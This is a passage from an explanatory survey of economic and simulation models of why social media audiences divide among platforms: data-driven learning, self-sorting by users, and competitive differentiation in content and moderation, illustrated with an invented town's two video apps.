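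The ruling weakens the claim that people have nowhere else to go, but does less to show that they are well served. Boasberg relied on an experiment in which Instagram users with Reels, its short videos from strangers, spent almost 50% more time on the app than users without them. Users had said in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of those posts by 20%, the time users spent barely changed. Boasberg trusted what people did over what they said, whereas the behaviour of Cooper and Arnao's party guest is a bad guide to what he wants. Boasberg also left open whether the apps are worse than they would be with more competition. The FTC has appealed, and was still trying to revive the case in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

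Switching between similar apps also does little to reduce total risk, because the gain from a split depends on the difference between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Boasberg found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had converged.

### Too many platforms for the data

Dean and colleagues' main results assume that a platform knows its audience's average loss exactly, as if it had unlimited data. Under this assumption, dividing users doesn't reduce accuracy. Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Competing AI*, dropped the assumption and got a less favourable result. In their model, each predictor starts with a few examples. Users arrive one at a time, every predictor makes a guess, and the user picks one. Only that predictor receives the correct answer. Users can pick a predictor that is wrong, but they are $w$ times as likely to pick any given one that is right.

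Suppose a single app would be right 90% of the time, while two apps with half the data each are right 85% of the time and make independent errors. Both are then right in 72% of cases, and exactly one is right in 25.5%. If $w$ is 3, users pick the right app in three quarters of the cases where the two differ, so they get a correct prediction 91% of the time, slightly more than with one app. If $w$ is 2, they get a correct prediction 89% of the time, slightly less than with one app. With a very large number of apps, each has little more than its starting data and may be right only 55% of the time. Even if $w$ is 3, users get a correct prediction in only 79% of cases.

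Ginart and colleagues proved that for a middle range of $w$, and under some conditions on the data, the best number of predictors is more than one but finite. In one experiment with hand-posture data and 2,000 users, users got the best predictions when there were 16 predictors, each learning from about 125 users on average. In a simulation of competing recommenders with invented user tastes, results were also best with an intermediate number of recommenders.

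How much this matters in practice depends on how much data a platform needs. TikTok collects hundreds of thousands of reactions from a single heavy user, so halving its audience would probably make its predictions only slightly worse for most people. The loss would be larger for a small app, or for people whose language few others on the platform speak. A company short of data can also buy some, and Kwon and colleagues later added this option to the model.

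The other condition is that users can tell which platform is right for them, and platforms have reasons to make this difficult. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models software agents that collect recommendations from several platforms and choose among them on a user's behalf. In the model, platforms can exaggerate how well an item fits the user. If they all describe every item as perfect, the agent can only choose at random, and the user gets average quality. Zheng and colleagues proved that this is an equilibrium when agents keep no record of past exaggeration.

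Keeping a record helps, but the agent can check only the items its user consumes, so it needs more time when there are more platforms. Suppose a user's old platform offers items worth 0.5, one new platform offers items worth 1, 18 others offer items worth nothing, and every item is described as perfect. Over the first ten choices, the user gets at most 0.15 on average, compared with 0.5 before, even though a better platform is now available. In a simulated market built on Amazon data, average utility was still below that of the original platform at the end of the run.

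### When platforms choose how to learn

In all these models of learning, platforms retrain by a fixed rule. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022), two platforms instead choose their learning algorithms to attract users. These are bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines can learn a machine's average payoff only by playing it. A bandit algorithm decides when to play the machine that looks best so far and when to try another. For a recommender, the machines are items and the payoffs are users' enjoyment.

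Each platform commits to an algorithm, and then each of $N$ users picks a platform and stays there. All users have the same tastes, so nobody gains from having a separate model. This isolates the question of whether competition makes platforms serve people well. Let $R_A(n)$ be the utility each user gets from algorithm $A$ when $n$ users supply its data. Jagadeesan and colleagues use two benchmarks, the best a user could get as a platform's only user and the best that all users could get on one platform together. If the platforms keep their data separate, every equilibrium satisfies

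$$\max_A R_A(1) \;\le\; \text{user utility} \;\le\; \max_A R_A(N)$$

and every value in this range occurs in some equilibrium.

Suppose the best algorithm gives a user a benefit of 6 with only her own data and 9 with everybody's. A platform that has all the users and a mediocre algorithm gives them 6.5. Anyone who moves alone to a better-run rival gets at most 6, so everyone stays, although they would all get 9 if they moved together. Competition guarantees only that users of the large platform get at least 6. A late entrant has the same problem, because it must do better with one user's data than the incumbent does with everyone's.

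This supports Cooper and Arnao's account of the problem, but it also suggests that a new competitor may not do much to solve it. TikTok nevertheless entered the American market in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The model probably understates a new platform's chances because it restricts each person to a single platform. Someone could try TikTok for ten minutes and keep using Instagram, and TikTok would still get data from the visit to improve its recommendations.

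If the two platforms share their data, a large audience no longer protects a mediocre algorithm, but competition then discourages exploration. Exploring is worse for the user who receives the experimental recommendation, while the information benefits everybody. Each user would therefore prefer a platform that explores a little less and learns from other users' experiments, so a platform that explored as much as is best for the whole population would lose its users.

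Jagadeesan and colleagues analyzed this for a choice between an item of known value and one that might be better or worse. When both platforms use the same algorithm in equilibrium, users always get less than $\max_A R_A(N)$. If users also value future enjoyment as much as present enjoyment, they get more than $\max_A R_A(1)$. In that case, sharing data rules out both the worst and the best outcomes possible with separate data.

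### Costs that fall on other people

Total risk adds up each user's loss on her own feed and leaves out the feed's effects on other people. Suppose a resident enjoys clips that make false claims about the bypass and then votes based on them. Her loss is zero, and her neighbours' losses don't change. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) also leaves out these effects, since it measures a market's value by the quality users receive from their best available platform. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that dividing groups may cause harm that their measure misses, and write that whether the benefits outweigh this harm depends on the application.

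One possible harm is a loss of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. When the whole town watches the council debate on Alder, a resident can bring it up with a stranger and expect to be understood. If Alder and Birch each show their own users a different but equally good summary, residents are just as well informed but can no longer assume that a stranger saw the same thing.

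In the better division of the town, two random residents have a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 chance of using different apps, and the average resident's loss is 1.0 lower than with one app. If the harm to a resident from losing common ground is proportional to the share of people who use the other app, the division does more harm than good only if having no app in common with anybody would harm her by more than 1.0 / 0.32, or about 3.1. That is roughly the loss of someone whose feed is 1.8 news clips away from what she wants. People's choices of app wouldn't reveal the full harm. Someone who moves to the smaller app loses common ground with many residents, and the total harm to them is as large as the harm to her, but she has no reason to consider it when she chooses.

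## The view that users divide themselves

Under the learning explanation, supporters and opponents of the bypass who watch the same kinds of clips have no reason to use different apps. They might still choose different apps because people like the company of those who agree with them. On this second view, users would divide even if every platform had a perfect recommendation model, or none at all.

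### Separation without a recommender

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become sharply segregated even if its residents have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) adapts Schelling's model to forums and chat groups. The simulated users start scattered at random across separate communities, and no algorithm chooses what they see.

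Suppose the town has many forums of ten people, and people leave a forum if fewer than 30% of its other members share their view of the bypass. With random membership, about a third of the forums begin with a split of seven to three or worse. In a seven-to-three forum, each of the three has only two allies among the nine others, or 22%, and leaves. A forum split six to four keeps all its members at first, since each of the four has three allies among nine. But if two more people join the larger side, each of the four has three allies among eleven, or 27%, and they leave too. People who would have stayed in a forum where most members disagreed with them end up in one where everybody agrees.

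Algorithms may still add to this division. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models, describes one in which individual biases alone produce echo chambers, and social and algorithmic filters then deepen the separation.

### A trap for people who want variety

Schelling's residents tolerate people unlike themselves but don't seek them out. Banisch, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *The social dilemma of online segregation*, studied users who do want to meet the other side. Each user has one of two opinions, +1 or −1, which never changes. In every round she posts on one of several platforms or stays silent, which earns her nothing. If $O$ is the average opinion on a platform, a user with opinion $o$ who posts there receives the reward

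$$r = (1-\mu)\,o\,O + \mu\,(1-|O|)$$

The first term, approval, is positive among allies and negative among opponents. The second, diversity, is highest when the platform is evenly mixed. The weight $\mu$ is how much users care about diversity relative to approval.

Users learn the rewards only by trying platforms. Each user keeps an estimate $Q$ of each platform's reward and, after a visit, moves that platform's estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward she just received. She picks a platform with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so she mostly returns to platforms that have given her high rewards and occasionally tries another. In most of the simulations, $\beta$ is 8.

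Suppose $\mu$ is 0.6, so people care more about diversity than approval. Each user's utility is 0.6 on an evenly mixed platform and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on a platform with only one side. If the town has divided into two echo platforms, everyone would gain by mixing. But a lone supporter who moves to the opponents' platform gets 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.4. She goes back because she meets only disapproval there, and one person does not make the platform diverse.

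For anyone on the smaller side of a platform, the reward simplifies to $\mu - |O|$. This is more than the $1-\mu$ she gets among her own side only if the smaller side makes up more than a share $1-\mu$ of the platform's users, which is 40% in this case.

Mixed platforms are also unstable. Suppose chance shifts two evenly mixed platforms so that one has 55% supporters and the other has 55% opponents. A supporter gets 0.58 on the first and 0.50 on the second, and an opponent gets the reverse. Each group drifts towards the platform where it is the majority, which increases the imbalance.

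Banisch and colleagues worked out which outcomes are stable in a version with two platforms, where users also learn what the platform they did not choose would have paid:

| Weight on diversity, μ | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | One-sided platforms, which is also what users like best |
| 0.5 to 0.64 | One-sided platforms, although users would all prefer mixed ones |
| 0.64 to 0.79 | Either one-sided platforms or one large mixed platform beside a small one-sided one |
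| 0.79 to 0.875 | Only the large mixed platform beside a small one-sided one |
| Above 0.875 | Evenly mixed platforms, with users indifferent between them |

The 2024 preprint *A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation* has the same thresholds. In the full simulation, with five platforms and users who learn only from their own visits, the one-sided outcome lasted until $\mu$ reached about 0.76, and the large mixed platform disappeared below about 0.6.

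To derive the highest threshold, suppose supporters come to value the first platform slightly more than the second, by an amount $d$, and opponents value the second more by the same amount. The average opinion on each platform then shifts by about $\beta d/2$ in opposite directions, which creates a new difference in rewards of $(1-\mu)\beta d$. If this is larger than $d$, the division grows, which happens whenever $\mu$ is below $1 - 1/\beta$. This threshold is 0.875 when $\beta$ is 8, but would be 0.75 if $\beta$ were 4. The thresholds depend on how consistently people return to what has worked for them, so one shouldn't read them as estimates for real users.

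When $\mu$ is between 0.64 and 0.79, the outcome depends on chance and history. Banisch and colleagues compared two runs with $\mu$ at 0.7 and identical starting estimates. In one, every platform became one-sided and users received about 0.3 each. In the other, a single mixed platform attracted more than 80% of the activity and its users received nearly 0.7 each. A population in the worse state stays there until something disturbs it. Adding a new platform with no reputation on either side lowered the level of $\mu$ needed to escape by about 0.1. A bonus of 0.05 for everyone on the new platform lowered it by only about 0.02 more, but the same bonus for whichever side was in the minority there lowered it by about 0.08.

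The model leaves out friends and audience size, so a platform with ten users benefits a user as much as one with ten million. Friendships between camps could keep users on a mixed platform, or friendships within each camp could make an echo platform harder to leave.

The reward also depends on the platform's average opinion, as if everyone saw a random sample of its posts. But if the invented town's app Alder shows supporters of the bypass mostly clips by other supporters, they get approval without switching platforms. A recommender that narrows each person's feed may therefore reduce platform sorting, because it removes the discomfort that would have made people leave.

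### When opinions can change

In *Social media battle for attention*, Somazzi, Ferro and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a model in which opinions change and users divide their time between two platforms. An opinion can be any number, with its sign showing which side a person is on and its size showing how extreme they are. Opinions drift back to zero without contact, but every contact pushes a person toward the other person's side, so contact with allies makes people more extreme.

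Each platform's recommender determines who meets whom. The chance that it connects two people is proportional to $d^{-h}$, where $d$ is the distance between their opinions and $h$ measures the platform's homophily. Someone four units away is a quarter as likely to be a contact as someone one unit away when $h$ is 1, and a sixty-fourth as likely when $h$ is 3.

Users want a fraction $\phi$ of their contacts to be with people whose opinions are far from their own, and their satisfaction falls with the square of any deviation from $\phi$. They can't choose their contacts, but they can shift their time towards whichever platform brings them closer to the mix they want.

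Somazzi and colleagues first set $\phi$ to 0.2, meaning people want one contact in five to be with someone distant. The best single platform for these users has $h = 3$. Replacing it with two platforms, one with $h = 2$ and one with $h = 1$, raises average satisfaction by about 40% and hardly changes the spread of opinions, which measures ideological polarisation. The most active tenth of users, who are also the most extreme, move entirely to the more homophilic platform, while the rest spend only about 30% of their time there. Moderates therefore hear less from extremists and are less likely to become extreme themselves. The platforms separate moderates from extremists rather than one political side from the other.

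The benefit disappears if people want less disagreement. With $\phi$ at 0.1, satisfaction is highest when both platforms are strongly homophilic, and the spread of opinions increases. Even with $\phi$ at 0.2, two platforms with $h$ at 5 leave users less satisfied and more polarised than the best single platform, because users can't meet the other side on either one. Somazzi and colleagues call for surveys and experiments to measure $\phi$, since the case for separation depends on it.

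Users can value disagreement in both models, but separation helps them in the model of Somazzi and colleagues and traps them in that of Banisch and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat visits to opponents. Somazzi and colleagues add up all of a user's contacts, so she could get exactly the mix she wants by spending 80% of her time on a platform full of allies and 20% on one full of opponents. In the model of Banisch and colleagues, every visit to the other side is unpleasant in itself. With $\mu$ at 0.6, the same division of time would yield 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24, less than the 0.4 from staying among allies.

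It matters whether people experience opponents as a source of variety or as a hostile audience. This may differ between reading and posting, since people can read the other side's arguments without exposing themselves to its replies. Banisch and colleagues model where people post, while Somazzi and colleagues model whom they are exposed to.

The other differences concern opinions. With only two opinions, there are no moderates to escape from extremists, and because opinions are fixed, separation can't change ideological polarisation. The trap harms people by giving them less variety than they want. Somazzi and colleagues don't show that users would separate without algorithms, because recommenders choose all the contacts in their model.

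They also found that polarisation can persist when people spend most of their time on a platform that has no effect on their opinions, as long as the other platform is homophilic and influential enough. An experiment that changes the feed on one platform could then show no effect on opinions even though feeds on another platform are polarising users.

### How a platform's rules decide who joins

People can only sort themselves among the platforms on offer, and platforms differ in what they allow. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, modelled how such rules affect membership. Each user posts at one point on a line, which could run from left to right in politics, and likes posts within some range of it. She joins, or stays, if the share of the platform's posts that she likes is at least

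$$\theta = \frac{\lambda b}{1+\lambda b}$$

Here $b$ is how much a disliked post bothers her compared with the pleasure of a liked one, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of disliked posts that the platform's personalisation doesn't filter out. If the two feelings are equally strong and there is no filter, she needs to like half of all posts. If the filter hides a third of the posts she dislikes, she needs to like only 40%.

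Moderation in this model means allowing only posts within a certain range, and banning a few people can make a community much larger. Suppose 999 people all like the same posts, and one troll, who enjoys every post, writes only things that nobody else can bear. If the troll is the first to join an empty platform, the next person dislikes everything there and stays away, and so does everyone after her. With a rule against such posts, all 999 would join. This result depends on the order of arrival, because a troll who joined after a hundred ordinary users would drive nobody out.

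Better personalisation can have the opposite effect. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a sports forum; the numbers used here are invented. A football forum has 55 members who post match reports and like only those, and 45 who post transfer news and like everything. Another 50 people want to post about a single club and like only club posts and transfer news. Without a filter, people use the forum only if they like at least half the posts. The club fans would like only 45%, so they stay away. The forum then starts hiding a third of the posts each person dislikes, which means people need to like only 40% of all posts. The club fans join. Match reports now make up just over a third of all posts, so the people who wanted them leave. The forum ends up with 95 members instead of 100, and with no match reports.

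This forum could solve its problem by banning club posts, but Dwork and colleagues proved that, for some populations, better personalisation shrinks the community even if the platform always chooses the best range of permitted posts.

A ban can also create a competitor. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a platform can hold 95% of the population by excluding a small group at one edge. When a new platform opens with no restrictions, the excluded group joins it. The people closest to that group in outlook follow, because they like everything on the new platform but not everything on the old one. Then their neighbours on the line move for the same reason, and the old platform keeps only 10% of the population. With other populations, an established platform can choose among many different rules without losing anybody. The outcome depends on how far people's tastes overlap, so the model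 alone can't predict whether a stricter policy on a real platform would drive away its users or protect it.

### Simulated users

The models discussed so far represent each person with a few numbers. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) instead uses a language model to simulate users. The study took 500 respondents from a large survey of American voters and turned each one's answers into a written persona, with details such as age, religion, party and interests. GPT-4o-mini then acted as each persona on a simple network. At each step, one user either posted about a news story or reposted something from a timeline of ten posts, and could also follow other users.

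After 10,000 steps, the users had sorted themselves by party. On average over five runs, only about 8% of the links between them crossed party lines. Larooij and Törnberg suggest a cycle in which people repost partisan material, and the reposts determine whom others see and therefore whom they follow.

Half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow, so the network did rank posts, although not by politics. The paper therefore isn't quite right to describe the partisan division as happening without recommendation algorithms. A better test is the variant that showed those posts in chronological order, which made attention much less concentrated on a few users but did not reduce the division. Showing users more posts from the other party also had little effect. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning was the most effective of six changes, but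 it raised the share of links across party lines only to about 13%.

All of this depends on whether language models choose whom to associate with as people do. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked six models to pick friends for 50 invented Americans. In the networks from the model that was most realistic overall, cross-party friendships were 66% or 82% rarer than chance would produce, depending on the method. The corresponding figure in a study of Twitter was 47%, which probably overstates the division because the study covered people who followed politicians. Two of the other models, including GPT-4o, produced no cross-party friendships.

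Törnberg co-wrote a more damaging criticism, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), which reran the simulation and changed only the personas. The full descriptions told users, for example, that they were strong Democrats, had voted for Joe Biden, and loved or hated particular politicians and groups. With these personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Michailidis and colleagues then removed the users' party, vote, loves and hates, but kept statements such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal". The share of links across party lines rose towards 21.5%, the figure for American state legislators on Twitter. Removing those details from the profiles that other users could see made little difference.

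The division in the original simulation therefore came largely from how the researchers had described the users. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem starts with the survey, which records the party someone supports but not how often she thinks about it. A language model given this answer in its instructions treats it as relevant to every decision. No description they tried matched all the real-world figures they checked, so they don't claim to have found the right one.

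Simulations of this kind can still be useful for other questions. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users reacted to extra news posts in the same direction as people had in an experiment. But that test covered engagement with news, not whom people follow. Larooij and Törnberg's finding that the design of the feed hardly matters is also doubtful, because any feed may do little to bring together simulated users who are instructed to hate the other party.

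## The view that rivalry for audiences pushes platforms apart

Platforms may also choose to differ from each other. A company that offers the same thing as its rival has to compete for every user, so its managers may prefer to attract people the rival neglects. Economists have studied this choice for almost a century, and their conclusions depend mostly on how the companies earn money and what people do when no option suits them.

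### Two services on a line

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined customers living at even intervals along a street with two shops. He pointed out that the street could represent any taste, such as how sour people like their cider. In the invented town, it can represent the share of bypass clips that a resident wants to favour the road. These preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and residents below 0.5 oppose the road. The town's two video apps, Alder and Birch, each show all their users a single mix, and residents use whichever app's mix is closer to the one they want.

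Suppose both apps are free and earn the same amount from every user. If Alder is at 0.25 and Birch at 0.75, each has half the town. Alder can then move to 0.6, which puts the border between the audiences at 0.675 and gives Alder 67.5% of residents. The firmest opponents of the road dislike the change, but they stay because Birch is even further from what they want. Birch can respond by moving just past Alder to 0.59, and the apps keep leapfrogging until both are at 0.5, where neither can gain by moving. Hotelling saw the same pull towards the middle in American party politics and in much else, and concluded that "Methodist and Presbyterian churches are too much alike; cider is too homogeneous".

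Retraining alone would have kept these apps apart, because it would have left Alder at 0.25, the average taste of everyone below 0.5. A company that maximises its audience ignores the people who will use its app anyway and moves towards those who might leave. This makes residents worse off, as the average squared distance between what they want and what they get rises from 0.021 with the apps at 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.083 with both at 0.5.

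*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) shows that Hotelling's 1929 conclusion, that two shops setting their own prices would crowd together, does not follow from his model. When the shops are close but not in the same spot, each can take all the customers by undercutting the other, so no pair of prices is stable. The paper then lets the cost of travel grow with the square of the distance instead of in proportion to it. With this change, stable prices exist for any two locations, and each shop gains by moving as far as possible from the other.

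Suppose Alder and Birch charge for subscriptions, and a resident's dislike of an app is the squared distance between its mix and the one she wants. At opposite ends of the line, each app charges 1 and has half the town, so it earns 0.50 per resident. If Alder moves in to 0.25, its share rises to 54%, but the apps are now closer substitutes and competition brings its price down to 0.81. It then earns 0.44 per resident, less than if it had stayed at the end. Residents gain nothing on average from having the apps at the ends instead of both in the middle, because the average squared distance is 0.083 in both cases.

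Free apps can also separate if people would rather use nothing than an app that doesn't suit them. Suppose residents ignore any app more than 0.35 away from what they want. With both apps at 0.5, each has 35% of the town, and the people at the two ends use neither. Alder can raise its share to 42.5% by moving to 0.35. It gains nothing by going further out, since it already reaches everybody at that end. If it moved back toward the center, it would lose two residents at the edge for each one it gained in the middle. Birch settles at 0.65 for the same reason. The two still end up closer together than would be best for their customers, as Hotelling observed about such cases.

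### What advertising changes

Most large platforms charge no subscription, so the free version of the model seems the better fit. Research on older media supports a similar conclusion. *Content and advertising in the media* (Peitz and Valletti, 2008) compares television channels funded only by advertising with channels that also charge viewers. The pay channels always made their content as different as possible, whereas the free ones tended to be more alike. *Press advertising and the ascent of the `Pensée Unique'* (Jaskold Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac, 2001) uses a model of newspapers and finds that advertising income can lead editors to moderate their political message. According to *The Media and Advertising*, broadcasters may choose content at opposite extremes when demand for advertising is weak, because they then depend on subscriptions and want to avoid a price war. Strong demand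 for advertising can make their content nearly identical.

But ads act much like a price, because users give up time to look at them. A platform whose users have no close substitute can show them more ads, just as a newspaper in that position can charge more. This restores some of the incentive to be different, although how much depends on how strongly people dislike ads. People can also stop using apps altogether, as residents do in the version where they ignore distant apps. Advertising-funded platforms therefore have a reason to stay near the middle, but not necessarily to take the same position.

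### News that suits its readers

On Hotelling's line, people's tastes are simply given. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, asked what happens when the taste is for having one's beliefs confirmed. In their model, newspapers receive some data $d$, such as a new unemployment figure, and report $n = d + s$, where $s$ is the slant. They slant by leaving out facts, not by inventing them. A reader with belief $b$ who buys a paper at price $P$ gets

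$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi\,(n-b)^2 - P$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of having news, $\chi$ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\phi$ measures how much she dislikes reading things that don't fit her beliefs. The newspapers commit to a way of slanting and then to a price. Readers then choose a newspaper before the news arrives.

Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and $\chi$ and $\phi$ are both 1. A single newspaper aims at the average belief, 0, if those beliefs are close enough together for one paper to serve every reader. Two competing papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the beliefs of their most extreme readers. If the data are neutral, the single paper reports 0, while the competing papers report −0.75 and 0.75.

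Each rival charges 3 and has half the readers, so it earns 1.50 per reader in the market. If the left-wing paper moved in to −1, its share would rise to 54%, but its price would fall to 2.71 and it would earn 1.47. If it moved out to −2, it could charge 3.21, but its share would fall to 46% and it would again earn 1.47. Mullainathan and Shleifer add that one owner of both papers would still give each camp its own paper, but would not slant either beyond the views of its most extreme readers, because the two papers would not be competing on price. Rivalry therefore explains only the part of the slant that goes beyond what a single owner would choose in serving both camps.

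The result requires readers who enjoy confirmation and disagree with one another. If readers want only accuracy, they get unslanted news whether there is one paper or two. If they all share the same belief, both papers slant towards it, and competition only lowers their prices. It also matters that most readers buy only one paper, because someone who reads both can put the full story together from the facts that each prints and the other omits. Free services don't compete on price, so only the incentive to move towards the middle remains, unless the number of ads acts as a price.

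Gul and Pesendorfer (2012), in *Media and Policy*, studied how specialised media could push political parties apart without any change in what voters want. Two parties with their own policy preferences each announce a policy. Voters see both policies but don't know the current circumstances, which affect what would be best for them. Newspapers know the circumstances, and each can endorse a party or stay neutral. Readers want a paper that agrees with the view they would hold if informed. A lone newspaper would offend some of its readers by endorsing either party, so it stays neutral and voters learn nothing from it. Competing papers each serve a narrow range of readers and can give them clear endorsements.

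Suppose that the median voter's ideal policy is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on circumstances. If she knows nothing about the circumstances, she votes for the party closer to 0. A left-wing party that moves to −0.25 while its opponent stays at 0 is then certain to lose. If she reads a newspaper that endorses whichever party suits her, she votes for the left whenever her ideal policy is below −0.125, which happens 37.5% of the time. A party that cares about policy may accept those odds, so both parties move away from the middle.

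In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the parties polarise ideologically, and the electorate votes as if it were well informed. The key assumption is that readers prefer a neutral paper to one that agrees with them only half the time. If readers preferred even an opinion they disagreed with to none, a monopolist would have no reason to stay neutral.

### What to cover, and how well

Competition can divide an audience even if nobody wants their views confirmed and no outlet slants its reporting. *Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2022) models news firms that decide which aspects of a proposed policy to investigate. Some aspects affect everybody in the same way, while others benefit some people at the expense of the rest. Each firm has limited capacity, so providing more information about one aspect means providing less about the others. Each voter chooses at most one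 firm, learns from it and then votes. The chance that the policy goes ahead equals its share of the vote.

In a small version of the model, each resident of the town cares about two issues in the vote on the bypass. One is whether the design is sound. A sound design is worth 1 to everybody, and an unsound one is worth −1. The other is how the bypass affects the resident's own group. Half the town lives on two streets, and the new traffic pattern will make one street gain 1.5 and the other lose 1.5. The other half is made up of owners and tenants, and one of these groups will gain 1.5 and the other lose 1.5 from the way the council pays for the road. Nobody yet knows any of these outcomes, and all the possibilities are equally likely. A news app has the staff to investigate one question.

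If a resident decided the matter alone, knowing whether the design is sound would be worth 0.5 to her, since she would gain 1 half the time and reject the road otherwise. Knowing the answer to her divisive question would be worth 0.75. A single app investigates the design because it can sell that information to everyone for 0.5, whereas it could sell the answer to either of the other questions for 0.75 to only half the town. With two apps, one covers traffic and the other covers payment. If both covered the design, competition would push the price down to zero.

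With one app, everybody votes for a sound road and against an unsound one, and each resident gains 0.5 on average. With two apps, the street that benefits votes for the road and the other street votes against it, and owners and tenants split in the same way. The road gets exactly half the vote whether or not the design is sound, and the average gain is zero. Each resident has chosen the information most useful to her, but her neighbours' choices cancel its effect, and nobody votes on their shared question of whether the design is sound.

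Perego and Yuksel proved that in a large enough society, more competition leaves every voter with a worse policy outcome, and that cheaper news doesn't make up for it. The proof depends on each source having limited capacity to cover topics and on each voter using only one source. An app with a large stock of clips can cover a local project's design, traffic and payments, but its users have limited time, so a resident might still watch only the clips about her street.

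Jann and Schottmüller (2025), in *Manufactured Ignorance*, went further and put no limit on how accurate broadcasters could be. Consumers in their model have no prior bias and agree that accurate news is better, but they also want to know what the people around them think. This motive is plausible, since 72% of American adults in a survey they cite said they follow the news partly because they enjoy talking about it. Two broadcasters first choose how accurate to be, at no cost, and then set prices.

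If two broadcasters both report the truth perfectly, their broadcasts are interchangeable and they can charge very little. If one becomes less accurate, it loses some of its audience, but those who remain watch partly to find out what its other viewers believe, which the accurate broadcaster can't tell them. These viewers are slower to switch when the price goes up, so both broadcasters can charge more. For one standard kind of noise in the reports, there are equilibria in which both broadcasters are moderately inaccurate, and others in which one is perfectly accurate and the other very inaccurate. Consumers are worse off in all of these equilibria than with two accurate broadcasters.

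In this argument, companies can profit from dividing an audience because people want common ground. This requires people to mix mainly with others who have similar tastes, so that a broadcaster's viewers value understanding one another. Jann and Schottmüller write that a higher price can also mean more advertising, so the argument can apply to free services.

All these results depend on whether people use one source or several. *Media market structure and confirmatory news* (Panova, 2026) models outlets that try to seem competent by repeating what most people already believe. When two outlets seem equally competent, people consult both, so an outlet with surprising news can expect a competent rival to back it up. When one seems better, people use only that one, and each outlet has more reason to avoid looking wrong. Panova found that a second outlet makes honest reporting easier to sustain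 when people's beliefs are fairly firm, and harder when people are close to undecided. The dishonest outlets in this model all repeat the same belief, so they don't move apart.

### Rules as a market position

Social media platforms mostly don't write the posts they show, but they decide which ones to allow. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, treat moderation as a way for a platform to position itself as moderate or extreme. They rank users from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. They assume everybody agrees on the ranking, an assumption that suits graphic violence or threats better than party politics. In their model, a post bothers only users whose own posts are milder, and more extreme posts bother them more.

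Suppose people care only about reading, which is worth 0.32 to each of them. If the most extreme posts on the platform have a score of $m$, a user with score $x$ suffers a total annoyance of $(m^2 - x^2)/2$. Without any rules, $m$ is 1 and only people above 0.6 join, which is 40% of the population. If the platform removes everything above 0.8, even a user at 0 suffers an annoyance of only 0.64/2 = 0.32, so everyone below 0.8 joins. The platform loses the most extreme fifth of the population but doubles its audience from 40% to 80%.

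How a platform earns money affects the position it takes. Liu and colleagues found that a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate content than one funded by subscriptions, because it needs a large audience. But when both moderate, the subscription platform is stricter, since its users will pay more for a more pleasant site. The model has only one platform, so it shows why a company might want a position but not whether a rival would choose a different one.

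*Moderation as Strategy* (Khaw, 2026), a student dissertation in the University of Warwick's *Warwick Monash Economics Student Papers*, models competing platforms that decide which content providers to host by weighing advertising income against the cost of moderation. Consumers prefer a platform that is close to their politics and offers plenty of variety. In equilibrium, the platforms' efforts to offer more variety cancel out, and they differ only in their political tilt. The polarised outcome is the most robust and the most profitable, but it leaves moderates worse off. Generalist platforms would be best for society, but companies have too little incentive to keep them generalist. Khaw's platforms depend on advertising, as free television does, but unlike free television they move apart.

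Rivalry can also make platforms laxer without making them different. Madio and Quinn found that platforms moderate less as competition for attention intensifies, even though advertisers don't want their ads next to offensive posts. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) models how strict a dominant platform can be when a rival has no rules. In the model, a news source always wants people to believe the same thing. It reports truthfully when the facts support that belief and sometimes lies when they don't, but users stop believing it if it lies too often. Users also enjoy a platform more when their friends are on it, so they may lose their friends' company if they follow the source to the rival.

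Suppose the facts favour the source 20% of the time, and users stop believing it if it lies in more than 37.5% of the other cases. By lying that often, it persuades its audience 20% + 0.375 × 80% = 50% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of its audience would follow it to the rival. Persuading them half the time is equivalent to persuading its whole original audience 30% of the time. If the dominant platform permits lies in 12.5% of the unfavourable cases, the source does equally well by staying, because it persuades everyone 20% + 0.125 × 80% = 30% of the time. Under any stricter rule, the source and its followers leave. If only 30% would follow, the platform can forbid lying altogether and still keep the source. If everyone would follow, the source leaves under any limit below 37.5%.

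In this model, users never divide if the dominant platform is careful, but the threat of division weakens the platform's rules. Sasaki and Langbort acknowledge that this threat largely disappears if people can follow the source on the rival platform while still using the dominant one. The threat returns if people have so little time that using one platform means neglecting the other.

### One platform for every taste

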